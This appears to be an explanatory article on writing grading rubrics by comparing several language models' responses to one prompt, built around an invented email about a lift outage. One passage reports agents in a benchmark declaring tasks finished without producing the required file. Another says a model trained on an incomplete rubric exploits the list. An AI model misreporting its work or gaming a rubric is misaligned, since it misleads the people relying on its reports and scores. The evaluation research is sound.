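# Writing requirements for one task by comparing and criticising several models' responses

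## What the method is and why requirements are written after reading responses

Writing requirements from compared responses is a method for deciding what counts as an acceptable answer to one request to a language model. An analyst sends the request to several models, reads the answers side by side, notes what is wrong with each, and turns the notes into a list of conditions that any acceptable answer must meet. Developers use these lists to grade and train models. The lists are most useful for requests that have no single right answer, such as requests for a letter or medical advice, because a program cannot check the output against an answer key.

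The *prompt* is the single input that every model receives, including any context, and a *response* is one model's output. A *requirement* is a statement of what a response to this prompt must or must not do, which a reader can mark pass or fail. Many papers call it a criterion or a checklist item. The *rubric* is the full list of requirements for one prompt, usually with a weight for each. The *judge*, who may be a person or another language model, applies the requirements to a response.

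An invented case makes this concrete. Suppose the manager of a block of flats gives four models this prompt:

> Write an email of at most 120 words telling Ms Okafor, who uses a wheelchair and lives on the fourth floor, that the lift will be out of service from Monday 9 to Friday 13 March. We can offer help with shopping deliveries.

| Response | Length | What the email is like |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98 words | Includes an invented phone number |
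| B | 164 words | Complete, but too long |
| C | 87 words | Says "next week" and gives no dates |
| D | 110 words | Calls the outage a "minor inconvenience" |

All four emails offer the help with shopping. None says how Ms Okafor will get in and out of the building.

### What the requirements are for

To grade a response, the judge marks each requirement pass or fail and adds up the weights of those the response passes. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the calculation as

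score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where each w is the weight of a requirement and each c is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Dividing by the total weight puts every prompt on the same scale, however long its rubric. In their experiments an essential requirement weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. A response that passes an essential and an optional requirement but fails an important one therefore scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

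*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research questions and write reports, uses the same formula and then takes a plain average over its tasks, so every task counts equally regardless of the length of its rubric. *LifeSearch* uses "rubric" to mean a single item. Rubrics for professional work can be long. Those in *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, have 15 to 40 weighted items each.

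The same number can be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on medical and scientific prompts, sampling 16 responses to each prompt. They compared it with a model trained on a judge's rating from 1 to 10, given without a rubric. The best rubric-trained version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. For that version, the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall rating. Training on the weighted sum worked somewhat less well, so the result is stronger evidence for giving a judge explicit requirements than for using the weighted sum.

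A smaller experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a general framework for grading with rubrics, shows a more modest effect. Training raised the average rubric score on 81 held-out prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. The higher score is probably an overestimate, because it comes from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen using the same 81 prompts.

An incomplete rubric also does more harm in training than in grading, because a model trained on it learns to satisfy the list and nothing else, whereas a grader only gets a misleading score. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe this exploitation as overfitting to one brittle definition of quality.

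Their survey also separates a rubric for one prompt from a "constitution", a set of principles such as helpfulness or honesty that applies to every prompt. General principles take less work because they only have to be written once. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on one fixed list of generic requirements, such as that the response be concise and contain correct information. It did worse than the models trained on prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute this to generic items missing both what the particular prompt demands and how responses to it commonly fail. The generic list also gave every item equal weight, which may account for some of the difference, but their explanation is plausible. An analyst can learn what a prompt demands by reading it, but has to read responses to see how they commonly fail.

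### Where the practice comes from

Qualitative researchers have long taken notes first and found the categories afterwards. In *Grounded theory research*, Corbin and Strauss (1990) describe a version of this procedure for sociologists who want to build a theory from observations. The researcher begins with *open coding*, which means breaking the material into single events, comparing them and labelling them. Several moments in which a nurse soothes a patient might all receive the label "comfort work". In *axial coding*, the researcher then relates the categories to their subcategories. For comfort work, the researcher would look for the conditions that led to it, the context, the actions through which the nurse carried it out and the consequences, and would test each supposed link against further observations.

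People who evaluate language models have borrowed the terms "open coding" and "axial coding" and simplified them. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, in the guide by Husain and Shankar (2025), defines open coding as writing free-form notes on each recorded interaction with a model, and axial coding as sorting the notes into kinds of failure and counting them. In the original method, grouping already starts during open coding, and axial coding is largely about what gives rise to a category. Developers have kept the order of work, writing the notes first and then drawing the categories from them.

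The weighted list also comes from the marking of student work. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, contrasts two ways to mark an essay. In *holistic* grading, the teacher judges the essay as a whole, then mentions particular criteria to explain the judgment. In *analytic* grading, the teacher judges the essay separately on several criteria and combines the results, usually by a formula. Sadler traces analytic grading to Burt in 1920 and to the marking of school compositions, where the main aim was to make markers more consistent.

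A teacher's analytic rubric is typically a grid, with a row for each criterion and a description of each level of performance in the cells. The rubrics that developers write for language models are closer to a simpler scheme that Sadler calls "rate-weight-sum", in which the marker rates each criterion on a scale, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. The developers' version reduces the scale to two levels.

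### Why a list written in advance falls short

An analyst could write the whole rubric before any model has answered. Requirements written from the prompt alone are *prompt-derived*, and they can cover needs the prompt doesn't state. *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares model-written rubrics with human-written ones, gives the example of a walking tour for the elderly, which clearly needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the analyst hasn't read a response. Its annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no items for each instruction without seeing any responses. The stated reason is to prevent "post-hoc bias". An annotator who already prefers one response could easily write, without noticing, a list that this response passes.

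That is a serious reason, and it may be decisive for a benchmark that has to stay neutral between responses. But following it has a drawback, which Sadler described in university grading long before anyone graded chatbots. A marker sometimes finds that an essay is good or bad mainly because of a property the published criteria leave out. The marker can name the property and knows it is crucial, but cannot count it, because the teacher has in effect promised the students that only the published criteria will decide the grade.

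Sadler gives two causes. The first is that any list includes only some of the possible criteria. Published rubrics for written work commonly contain 6 to 12, while one collection that Sadler assembled from such lists had more than 50. The second is that teachers write their lists away from the marking, although a criterion gets part of its meaning from being applied to actual work. For example, "coherence" seems clear until the marker has to decide whether a particular essay has it.

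Sadler bases the argument on conversations with academics and on reasoning, not on an experiment, and recommends a return to holistic judgment rather than a longer list. One of the difficulties is much smaller with language models, though, because an analyst has made no promise to the models and can add the missing requirement and grade every response again. A requirement is *response-derived* if an analyst writes it because of something seen in a response.

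### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known observation of people changing their requirements as they read. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for language models' output, and watched nine industry practitioners use it. The practitioners included software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants, and all had experience building products on language models.

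GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each one in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks they were happy with. They could ask EvalGen to suggest criteria from the prompt, write their own, or start by grading outputs with a thumbs up or down. Seven began with criteria and two with grading.

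The researchers saw that participants needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. Several sounded doubtful as they graded, saying "I guess", and some went back to change earlier grades. The researchers used the term *criteria drift* for the change in an evaluator's standards that comes from grading outputs. Participants who had started from criteria regretted it, and one thought the tool should force everybody to look at 20 examples first. One of the two who had started by grading reported finding rules that were not in the prompt.

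The drift took two forms, and five of the nine participants showed both. Participants wanted to add criteria because they saw new types of bad output, and they changed what existing criteria meant. For example, two participants had required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with even one entity that wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns.

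Two participants also interpreted the ban on hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted no mention of Nike in the output, while the other wanted Nike listed without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, a search for the "#" character, which matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. Neither had reason to notice the ambiguity until they saw particular outputs. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

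Drift that adds a criterion for a newly discovered kind of failure improves the rubric. The change from "all" to "most" is harder to judge. The first version may have been too strict for the purpose, or the participants may have grown used to what the model could do and lowered their standard to match. The study provides no way to tell which, because the participants' own preferences were its only standard.

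The EvalGen study also suggests that a list written in advance from the prompt captures much of what matters, though it misses some criteria that people find by reading responses. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised at how well EvalGen's suggestions matched what they wanted, and after deleting some, they typically added only one or two criteria of their own.

It is unclear whether people eventually stop finding new criteria as they read more outputs. Shankar and colleagues concede that the criteria might have settled with more time, but they doubt it, because participants were adapting their standards to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would presumably change those standards again. They compare this to teachers, who often revise a rubric as they notice common errors in students' work. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*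 (2026), an ethnographic study of a team building a chatbot, offers limited evidence that criteria can settle. The team's experts checked their criteria against the chatbot's outputs and made no major structural changes when they later used the chatbot themselves. This is only one project, but it is consistent with the idea that the first outputs prompt most of the changes to the criteria.

Later studies have found the same drift in criteria. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, watched 15 practitioners make their criteria more specific or more general as they judged outputs, and sometimes change their own verdicts instead. This is not very surprising, since the tool was designed for revising criteria. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, also confirmed drift when they collected criteria before and after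 people saw outputs. However, *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) lists several evaluation tools that still make users state their criteria at the start.

The EvalGen participants read one model's outputs for many different tweets. An analyst who compares several models on a single prompt instead keeps the input fixed and varies the model. People's standards very likely change in this setting too, although the study did not test this. Because there are no new inputs to reveal new kinds of failure, whatever the analyst discovers has to come from differences among the responses, and so depends on which models wrote them.

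## Choosing the responses and reading them for failures

An analyst can only find failures that appear in at least one response, so the number of responses and the choice of models matter.

### How many responses to collect

Suppose that models commit a particular failure, such as inventing a phone number, in a fraction p of all the responses they might give to the prompt. A single response avoids it with probability 1 − p. If the responses are independent, all n of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of seeing the failure at least once is

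1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of responses with the failure (p) | 4 responses | 8 responses | 30 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 83% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 79% |

Four responses are enough to find very common failures, but even eight will probably miss a rare one. For an 80% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one response in twenty, the analyst needs 32 responses. The same arithmetic applies to interviews, and *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* explains that small samples reveal only the most common themes. An analyst who wants to see a failure twice, to be more confident that it isn't a one-off, needs still more responses. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) cites a calculation by Fugard and Potts in which 29 interviews give an 80% chance of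 hearing a theme twice if a tenth of people hold it.

The p in the formula is the rate of a single failure, and using an average over many failures overestimates the share that will be found. Suppose half of the possible failures each occur in 35% of responses and the other half each occur in 5%, so that the average is 20%. Eight responses will reveal about 97% of the common failures and 34% of the rare ones, or 65% overall, whereas using the average in the formula gives 83%.

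The formula also assumes that the reader notices every failure. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, a practitioner's guide, estimates that tired annotators can miss as many as half of the defects after looking at hundreds of samples. Few analysts will read hundreds of responses to one prompt, but a reader who noticed only half of the failures would have a 57% chance, not 83%, of catching a failure that occurs in one in five responses after reading eight.

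### Why the formula is too hopeful

Independence is the more serious problem. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a fifth of all models always invent a phone number when given this prompt and the rest never do, so p is 0.2 overall. With eight responses from eight unrelated models, the chance of seeing the failure is 83%, as the formula predicts. With eight responses from one model picked at random, it is 20%, because the seven extra samples only repeat what the first one did. If the eight models are four pairs of near-copies, the chance is 59%, the same as with four responses from unrelated models.

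Real models fall somewhere between these cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

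More recent models also share many of their mistakes. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a benchmark built on financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 passages. They had 27 of those errors in common, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on only two or three passages. The overlap could be due to similar training or to ambiguous passages.

The worst case for an analyst is a *shared failure*, a fault that comparison does not reveal because every response in the set has it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens on questions with checkable answers. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% is a rough estimate because it rests on so few problems. On graduate-level science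 questions that models had to answer in their own words, the rate was 12.7%.

Models in other large pools fail together less often. All 44 models failed on only two of the 483 *FinGREAT* passages, and for 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. But an analyst reads four or eight responses, not 67, and the models in a small set chosen from a pool all fail together at least as often as the whole pool does.

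### New models or more samples from the same one

Statisticians summarise correlation of this kind as an effective number of independent observations,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of the n observations. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, estimated ρ from 2.51 million answers by 15 small and medium-sized open models to questions about quantities that one can only estimate. Errors in two answers by the same model correlated at 0.906, and errors by different models at 0.591. By the formula, 30 answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent ones, and 30 from different models about 1.65. The same kind of calculation in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) makes five models worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, and *Nine Judges,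 Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts nine model judges at about 2.2.

These effective numbers don't belong in the sampling formula, because they measure how much an average over many questions improves as answers are added, while the analyst has one prompt and is looking for failures. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that once the question was fixed, the errors in a model's repeated answers were no longer correlated. The sampling formula therefore holds quite well for repeated samples of one model, but p is then that model's own failure rate on that prompt. The high correlation over questions means that a model tends to make much the same error every time it answers a given question. More samples from one model will reveal its occasional errors, but not the mistakes that only other models make.

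Written answers are harder to compare than multiple-choice ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A score near 1 means that two texts are very close. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

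In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that much of that similarity comes from answering the same request. Pairs of responses that expressed different ideas already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so some of the sameness was real. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for 750 metaphors about time. About 80% of the responses compared time to a river, while 23 other comparisons appeared in fewer than seven responses each. If failures follow the same pattern, a small set of responses will repeat the most common failure and miss most of the rare ones.

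A response from a new model is nevertheless more informative than another sample from a model already in the set, and this advantage seems to be growing. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared models released between 2024 and 2026 from five open model families, using 25 measures of content and style. Among the measures that changed significantly, responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of 22, and responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The models were fairly small, so the largest ones may behave differently.

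An analyst should therefore usually take one response from each of several models, by different developers where possible, before sampling any model again. The exception is a rubric for training one particular model, because the rubric has to detect that model's habits and repeated samples show how regular they are.

### Weak models and strong models

Weak models make gross errors that strong models mostly avoid. In *FailureScope* (2026), which sorts tasks by the way models fail them, smaller open models failed every problem in a group of word problems about people's ages, while the commercial models failed at most 20%. Someone who read only the commercial models' answers might never think to require correct arithmetic. That omission would be a serious gap in a rubric for training a small model.

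A model can also be too weak for its failures to be informative. *MyPCBench* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks on a personal computer. The weakest, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, scored zero on 164 of 184 tasks because it couldn't keep to the format for using its tools, and its runs broke down before anyone could classify its other faults. The stronger agents failed in more specific ways. The two Claude models sometimes ran a script that read the data and then declared the task finished without producing the saved file or other visible result that the user needed.

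For the email to Ms Okafor, a weak model might write a notice to all residents instead of a message to her. A strong model will address her properly but use a phrase that belittles her situation. The second kind of fault takes more care to find, but it separates acceptable responses from good ones once models have the basics right.

A sensible set is therefore mostly strong models, plus one or two weaker ones that can at least attempt the task. Using only the strongest models would be risky, because Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models share the most errors. This advice is an inference from tests with right and wrong answers, since none of these studies compared the rubrics that analysts wrote using different sets of models.

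### Preparing to read

The analyst begins with the prompt alone and lists what it requires. The prompt about the lift requires an email of at most 120 words telling Ms Okafor that the lift will be out of service, giving both dates and offering help with shopping. Ms Okafor uses a wheelchair and lives on the fourth floor, so the analyst should also note a question the prompt only implies, which is how she will leave the building.

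This list is the main protection against shared failures. Comparing responses shows what one has and another lacks, but if they all lack the same thing, the analyst will notice only if they expected to find it. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls writing a rubric before looking at any data a common mistake. Writing this list before reading the responses doesn't conflict with that advice, as long as the analyst treats the list as a reading aid and expects to change it.

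Next, somebody other than the reader, or a short script, should remove the models' names and shuffle the responses. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested how authorship labels affect readers' judgment. They showed 556 people pairs of passages, one by the novelist Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. With correct labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time. With the labels swapped, they chose it 61.5% of the time, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. Language models doing the same task shifted by 34.3 points.

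The labels in that experiment distinguished a human from an AI, and readers may care less about which company's model wrote a response. Model names did affect model judges in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), where ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rated texts as 8 to 10 points more informative when the texts were falsely labelled with the judge's own name.

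Even with the names hidden, an experienced reader may recognise a model from its first line. Qiu and colleagues found that models differ most in how they open and close a response.

The order of the responses matters mostly when a model helps read them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever response came first on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant overall preference. Order may affect people less, at least when they are professionals with clear instructions. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in one to four translations on the same screen, and a translation's position made very little difference to its score. Shuffling the responses takes almost no effort, so the analyst may as well do it whether or not a model is helping.

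### Taking notes

The translators' experiment also compared reading translations one at a time with reading three side by side. Side by side, the translators needed 53.7 seconds per passage of each translation, down from 77.8, and different translators gave more similar scores. However, they marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9. Zouhar and colleagues recommend the side-by-side version, which makes sense for scoring systems quickly and consistently. An analyst looking for failures has more reason to worry about the missing marks, even though some may have been false alarms. A cautious procedure is to read every response alone first and then compare them side by side.

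On each reading the analyst marks the exact passage that seems wrong and writes a free-form note beside it. The note should describe what is wrong with the response and leave the model's reasons for later, as Strick van Linschoten (2025) reports in *Error analysis to find failure modes* from a course by Husain and Shankar. A useful note also names the consequence for the person who receives the response. "Bad tone" will mean little a week later, but "treats five days without a lift as trivial to someone who can't use stairs" will still make sense. An omission has no passage to mark, so the analyst attaches the note to the unmet item on the list of demands.

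Husain and Shankar suggest that beginners record only the first failure in a response, because an early error can cause later ones, but add that they can tag all independent failures if they have time. The advice suits long records of an agent's work, where one wrong step can affect many later steps. In *MyPCBench*, for example, agents that skipped an application also tended to declare the task finished too early.

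With a handful of short responses to one prompt, it is better to record every independent failure, because each may lead to its own requirement. If one failure causes others, the analyst should record them under it. For example, if an email says only "next week", the missing start date and the missing end date count as one failure.

Seeing a fault in one response makes it easier to spot in the others, so whenever a new kind of failure appears, the analyst should recheck earlier responses for it. The software Husain describes automatically searches earlier records each time the reviewer adds a new pattern.

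### Grouping the notes

After the first full reading, the analyst sorts the notes into kinds of failure, a step developers call axial coding. Two notes belong together if the same correction would fix both. An invented phone number and an invented name for the repair company could both go under "facts that are not in the prompt". A missing end date would go in a different group, since correcting it means adding something.

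*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) shows the procedure on a larger scale. The researchers studied models' advice to people whose abusers use technology against them, and gave every imperfect response short labels, such as a wrong method for detecting spyware or a missing warning that changing settings might provoke the abuser. They merged similar labels, dropped those that did not recur, and ended with 45 patterns. Dropping one-off labels is reasonable for a large collection but not for a set of four responses, where a failure that appears once affects a quarter of the set.

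A language model can propose groups, but a person should read some of the records first. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise developers to annotate at least 30 records by hand before they ask an AI agent for suggestions. They warn that earlier suggestions can bias the reviewer, who may then miss failures that take knowledge of the product to spot. After the first 30, the agent searches the rest of a pool of about 100 varied records for similar failures, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The reviewer continues beyond 100 if they are still finding anything new. According to Strick van Linschoten's notes, Husain told the 2025 course that 100 was just a "magic number" to get people started.

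Husain and Shankar have in mind one application that receives many different inputs, so their 100 records vary with the users' requests. When there is only one prompt, the variety has to come from the choice of models.

Counts also mean different things in the two settings. If 40 of 100 varied records show the same failure, the developer learns roughly how often it affects users and can decide what to fix first. If three of four emails about the lift had the same fault, the count would depend on which four models the analyst picked, and the analyst would learn little from it about how much the fault matters to Ms Okafor. But the four emails are easier to compare because every model had the same information. If one response includes the dates and another doesn't, a harder request can't explain the difference. The advice to do the first pass by hand still applies, and for four or eight responses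 that pass can be the only one.

### When to stop

Researchers usually stop at *saturation*, the point at which more responses reveal no new kind of failure. Guest and colleagues give a rule for finding this point in interviews, which also works for responses. The researcher counts the different themes in the first four to six interviews, then counts the new themes in the next two or three and divides the second number by the first. If the result is at most 5%, or zero for a stricter test, the researcher can stop. Otherwise, the researcher moves the second group forward by one interview and calculates again.

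Suppose the first four responses show eight kinds of failure, the fifth adds one more, and the sixth adds none. The fifth and sixth responses have then added 1/8, or 12.5%, to the original count, so the analyst reads on. If the seventh also adds none, the figure for the sixth and seventh is zero and the analyst can stop. The two thresholds can lead to different decisions only when the first four responses show at least 20 kinds of failure, because with fewer, a single new kind exceeds 5%.

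Two responses without a surprise are weak evidence of saturation, however, because a failure that occurs in a fifth of responses has a 64% chance of appearing in neither. Saturation also depends on which models the responses come from. Repeated samples from one model will soon stop showing new failures, even if other models would have added many, so the analyst should try at least one unfamiliar model before stopping.

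### Deciding what counts as a failure

Some notes record the analyst's taste, a problem in the prompt, or a difference that doesn't matter, rather than a failure.

Taste is the hardest to rule out, because people who disagree about responses can all give reasons. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each pair of responses to an open-ended request, and the judges were divided on many pairs. Haverals and Martin found that evaluators would praise or fault the same feature of a passage depending on who they thought had written it, so giving a reason for a verdict doesn't prove that the reason came first. A better test is to ask what would go wrong for the recipient if the response were sent unchanged. The analyst can also show the passage to a second reader without revealing the verdict. If neither of them can name a consequence, the note probably records a preference. A preference can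 still become a requirement if it belongs to the person the response must please, such as the manager who will sign the email, but the analyst should label it as a preference.

If all or nearly all the responses share a fault, the analyst should re-examine the prompt. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gave 18 models families of four similar prompts, and different models tended to fail on the same prompt within a family. In families where at least three models failed, the most-failed prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. Something about particular prompts was therefore causing failures, beyond the general type of task. The analyst can check for this by rewording the suspicious part of the prompt, or supplying a missing fact, and running the models again. If the fault disappears, the prompt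 was at least partly responsible. The models may still be partly at fault, since a good response to an unclear request might include a question or state an assumption.

Harmless differences are the easiest to deal with, once the analyst has learned to expect them. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, openings, closings and the use of headers were among the features that differed most between models, and they are easy to notice when reading responses side by side. To judge whether a difference matters, the analyst can imagine swapping one version for the other. Replacing "Dear Ms Okafor" with "Hello Ms Okafor" in an email changes nothing that she needs to know or is likely to mind, but replacing "next week" with the actual dates gives her information she needs.

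### The notes on the four emails

Applied to the responses about the lift, the procedure gives these notes:

| Response | Passage | Note | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The phone number | Not in the prompt. If she needs help and rings it, she will reach a stranger or nobody. | Invented fact |
| B | The whole email | 164 words, which is 44 over the limit. Nothing essential is missing from the stated content. | Too long |
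| C | "next week" | No dates. She can't tell which day the outage starts or when it ends, so she can't plan around it. | Missing dates |
| D | "minor inconvenience" | She uses a wheelchair on the fourth floor. For her the outage may mean five days indoors. | Belittles the problem |
| All four | None | Nothing about how she will get in and out of the building. | Missing access |

The note on D comes closest to personal taste, since many building managers would call a lift repair a minor inconvenience and most residents wouldn't object. The phrase counts as a failure here because the prompt's details about Ms Okafor's wheelchair and her floor make it false for her. Without those details, the note would have recorded a preference about tone.

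The invented number in A is a failure, though a partly excusable one. An email that offers help should tell the reader how to accept it, and the manager supplied no contact details. The model could have invited Ms Okafor to reply to the email instead.

The last note comes from the list that the analyst made before opening the four emails. Comparing them would not have produced it, because they do not differ on the point. This omission, too, is partly due to the prompt. The manager mentions only help with shopping, so a model that described a stairlift or a temporary ground-floor room would have been inventing details, as A did. But a model could have asked Ms Okafor whether she needed to leave the building that week, or told the manager that the email included no arrangement for access.

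The table also gives a rough idea of how much is still missing. Four of the five kinds of failure occur in one email each, and the fifth, the missing access, occurs in four, which makes eight sightings. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule of thumb, takes the share of one-off sightings as the chance that the next sighting will be of a new kind, which here is about one half. Eight sightings are very few for such an estimate, but they give the analyst no reason to think that four emails were enough.

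## Turning a criticism into a requirement

The notes on the four emails describe faults in four particular texts, whereas a requirement has to apply to any email that a model might write for the same prompt. An analyst can get from one to the other in five steps:

1. Quote the fault, or name what is missing.
2. Say what harm it does to the task.
3. Find what makes it a fault, either in the words of the prompt or in what a competent reader infers from them.
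4. State the behaviour that every acceptable response shows.
5. Imagine a good response written quite differently, and check that it would pass.

A careful note already covers the first two steps. Email C gives only "next week", so Ms Okafor can't tell when the outage starts or ends. This is a fault because the prompt gives the dates, "from Monday 9 to Friday 13 March". The requirement "The email gives both dates of the outage, 9 March and 13 March" rejects C but accepts an email that uses the prompt's wording or one that reads "The lift will stop working on 9 March and should be running again after the 13th". The analyst's first attempt might require the prompt's exact words, which would fail the second of these emails even though it is good.

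The harm also determines how broad the requirement should be. Email A contains an invented phone number, but a ban on phone numbers would miss an invented email address, which would do Ms Okafor the same harm. The requirement "The email contains no contact detail that is absent from the prompt" covers both.

The third step removes criticisms that have no basis in the task. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026), a paper on training models with checklists, gives the example of a prompt that asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". It calls the checklist item "Is the response engaging?" spurious, because nobody asked for an engaging response. The researchers told the model that wrote their checklists to exclude anything a completely correct response could omit, even if including it would make the response better.

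*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), another paper on training with rubrics, shows why the fifth step is needed. A model wrote seven requirements for a question about the code that sets up a web form. All four sampled responses failed three of them, because those three specified one way of setting up the form and the responses used a different, equally valid way. An analyst who has just read one excellent response can easily make the same mistake by describing that response instead of what made it good.

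Training depends heavily on how well the requirements are written. Dash and colleagues trained a small model to follow instructions, changing only the source of the checklists and keeping the same judge. Before training, the model scored 73.9% on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. Training raised the score to 75.1% with checklists the model wrote itself, 82.4% with checklists by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true list of constraints behind each prompt. Most prompts have no true list to compare with, so these results don't show how to write the requirements.

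### Whether written comments contain enough to work from

The five steps assume that a reader's comments reveal the standard behind them. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with comments that reviewers attach to particular passages of a document. A model read these comments and wrote a rubric to explain them. Each criterion had to state when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from neighbouring criteria, and include examples of the original comments.

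One reviewer of students' research proposals wrote "Citation needed!" beside a claim about surgeons using augmented-reality headsets. The model turned this and similar comments into a criterion about specific factual claims, statistics and references to existing work that lack a citation. The criterion excludes general introductory statements, a limit that isn't in the comment itself.

To test a rubric, the researchers gave a model the rubric, a new document, and a passage the reviewer had commented on, and asked it to predict the comment. A judge scored how well the prediction matched the real comment, from 0 to 10. The researchers then showed the rubric-writing model where the predictions had gone wrong and the criteria behind each prediction, and it revised the rubric. After ten rounds, they kept the version that worked best on a separate set of documents.

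On average over nine tasks, predictions scored 2.90 without a rubric, 3.97 when the model was shown the three most similar past comments instead, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the revised one. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first conversion of comments into criteria. The revisions added little to the prediction scores, but they made the rubrics more complete. On the six tasks that had a reference rubric, coverage of its important criteria rose from 8.07 to 9.24 out of 10, while a score for avoiding inappropriate criteria fell slightly, from 7.99 to 7.80. After three rounds of rewriting with the revised rubrics, drafts met 4.30 more of the reference criteria than before, compared with 3.41 more when the model had no rubric.

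The averages make the method look stronger than it probably is for human comments. Only two of the nine tasks, the research proposals and a set of student essays, used comments by human reviewers. On those two, the full method scored 0.4 and 0.7 points higher than using no rubric. The other seven tasks, where it gained 2.4 points on average, used comments that a model had generated from an existing rubric, so there was a rubric to recover. Human reviewers may be less consistent, or may comment on things that no short list can predict. The model was also given the passages to comment on, so the experiment doesn't show that a rubric helps anyone find faults.

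Yoshida and colleagues wanted criteria that would apply to many documents of one kind. An analyst with one prompt has fewer comments to learn from, but can turn a criticism into a requirement more easily because they can check each requirement directly against that prompt.

### Required or forbidden behaviour

Most criticisms can be written as either a demand or a ban. "The email gives both dates" and "The email does not omit either date" pass and fail the same emails. The scoring guidelines in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) treat a criterion that rewards doing something as redundant with one that penalises failing to do it. A rubric should include only one, or a single fault will count twice.

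Affirmative requirements are safer than negated ones when the judge is a weaker model. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations in an affirmative and a negated version with the same meaning, and had six inexpensive models apply them. A model's verdicts on the two versions differed in 12% of cases with the criteria in English and 14% with them in Korean. At least one verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong. One Korean criterion was that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but then marked the criterion as violated.

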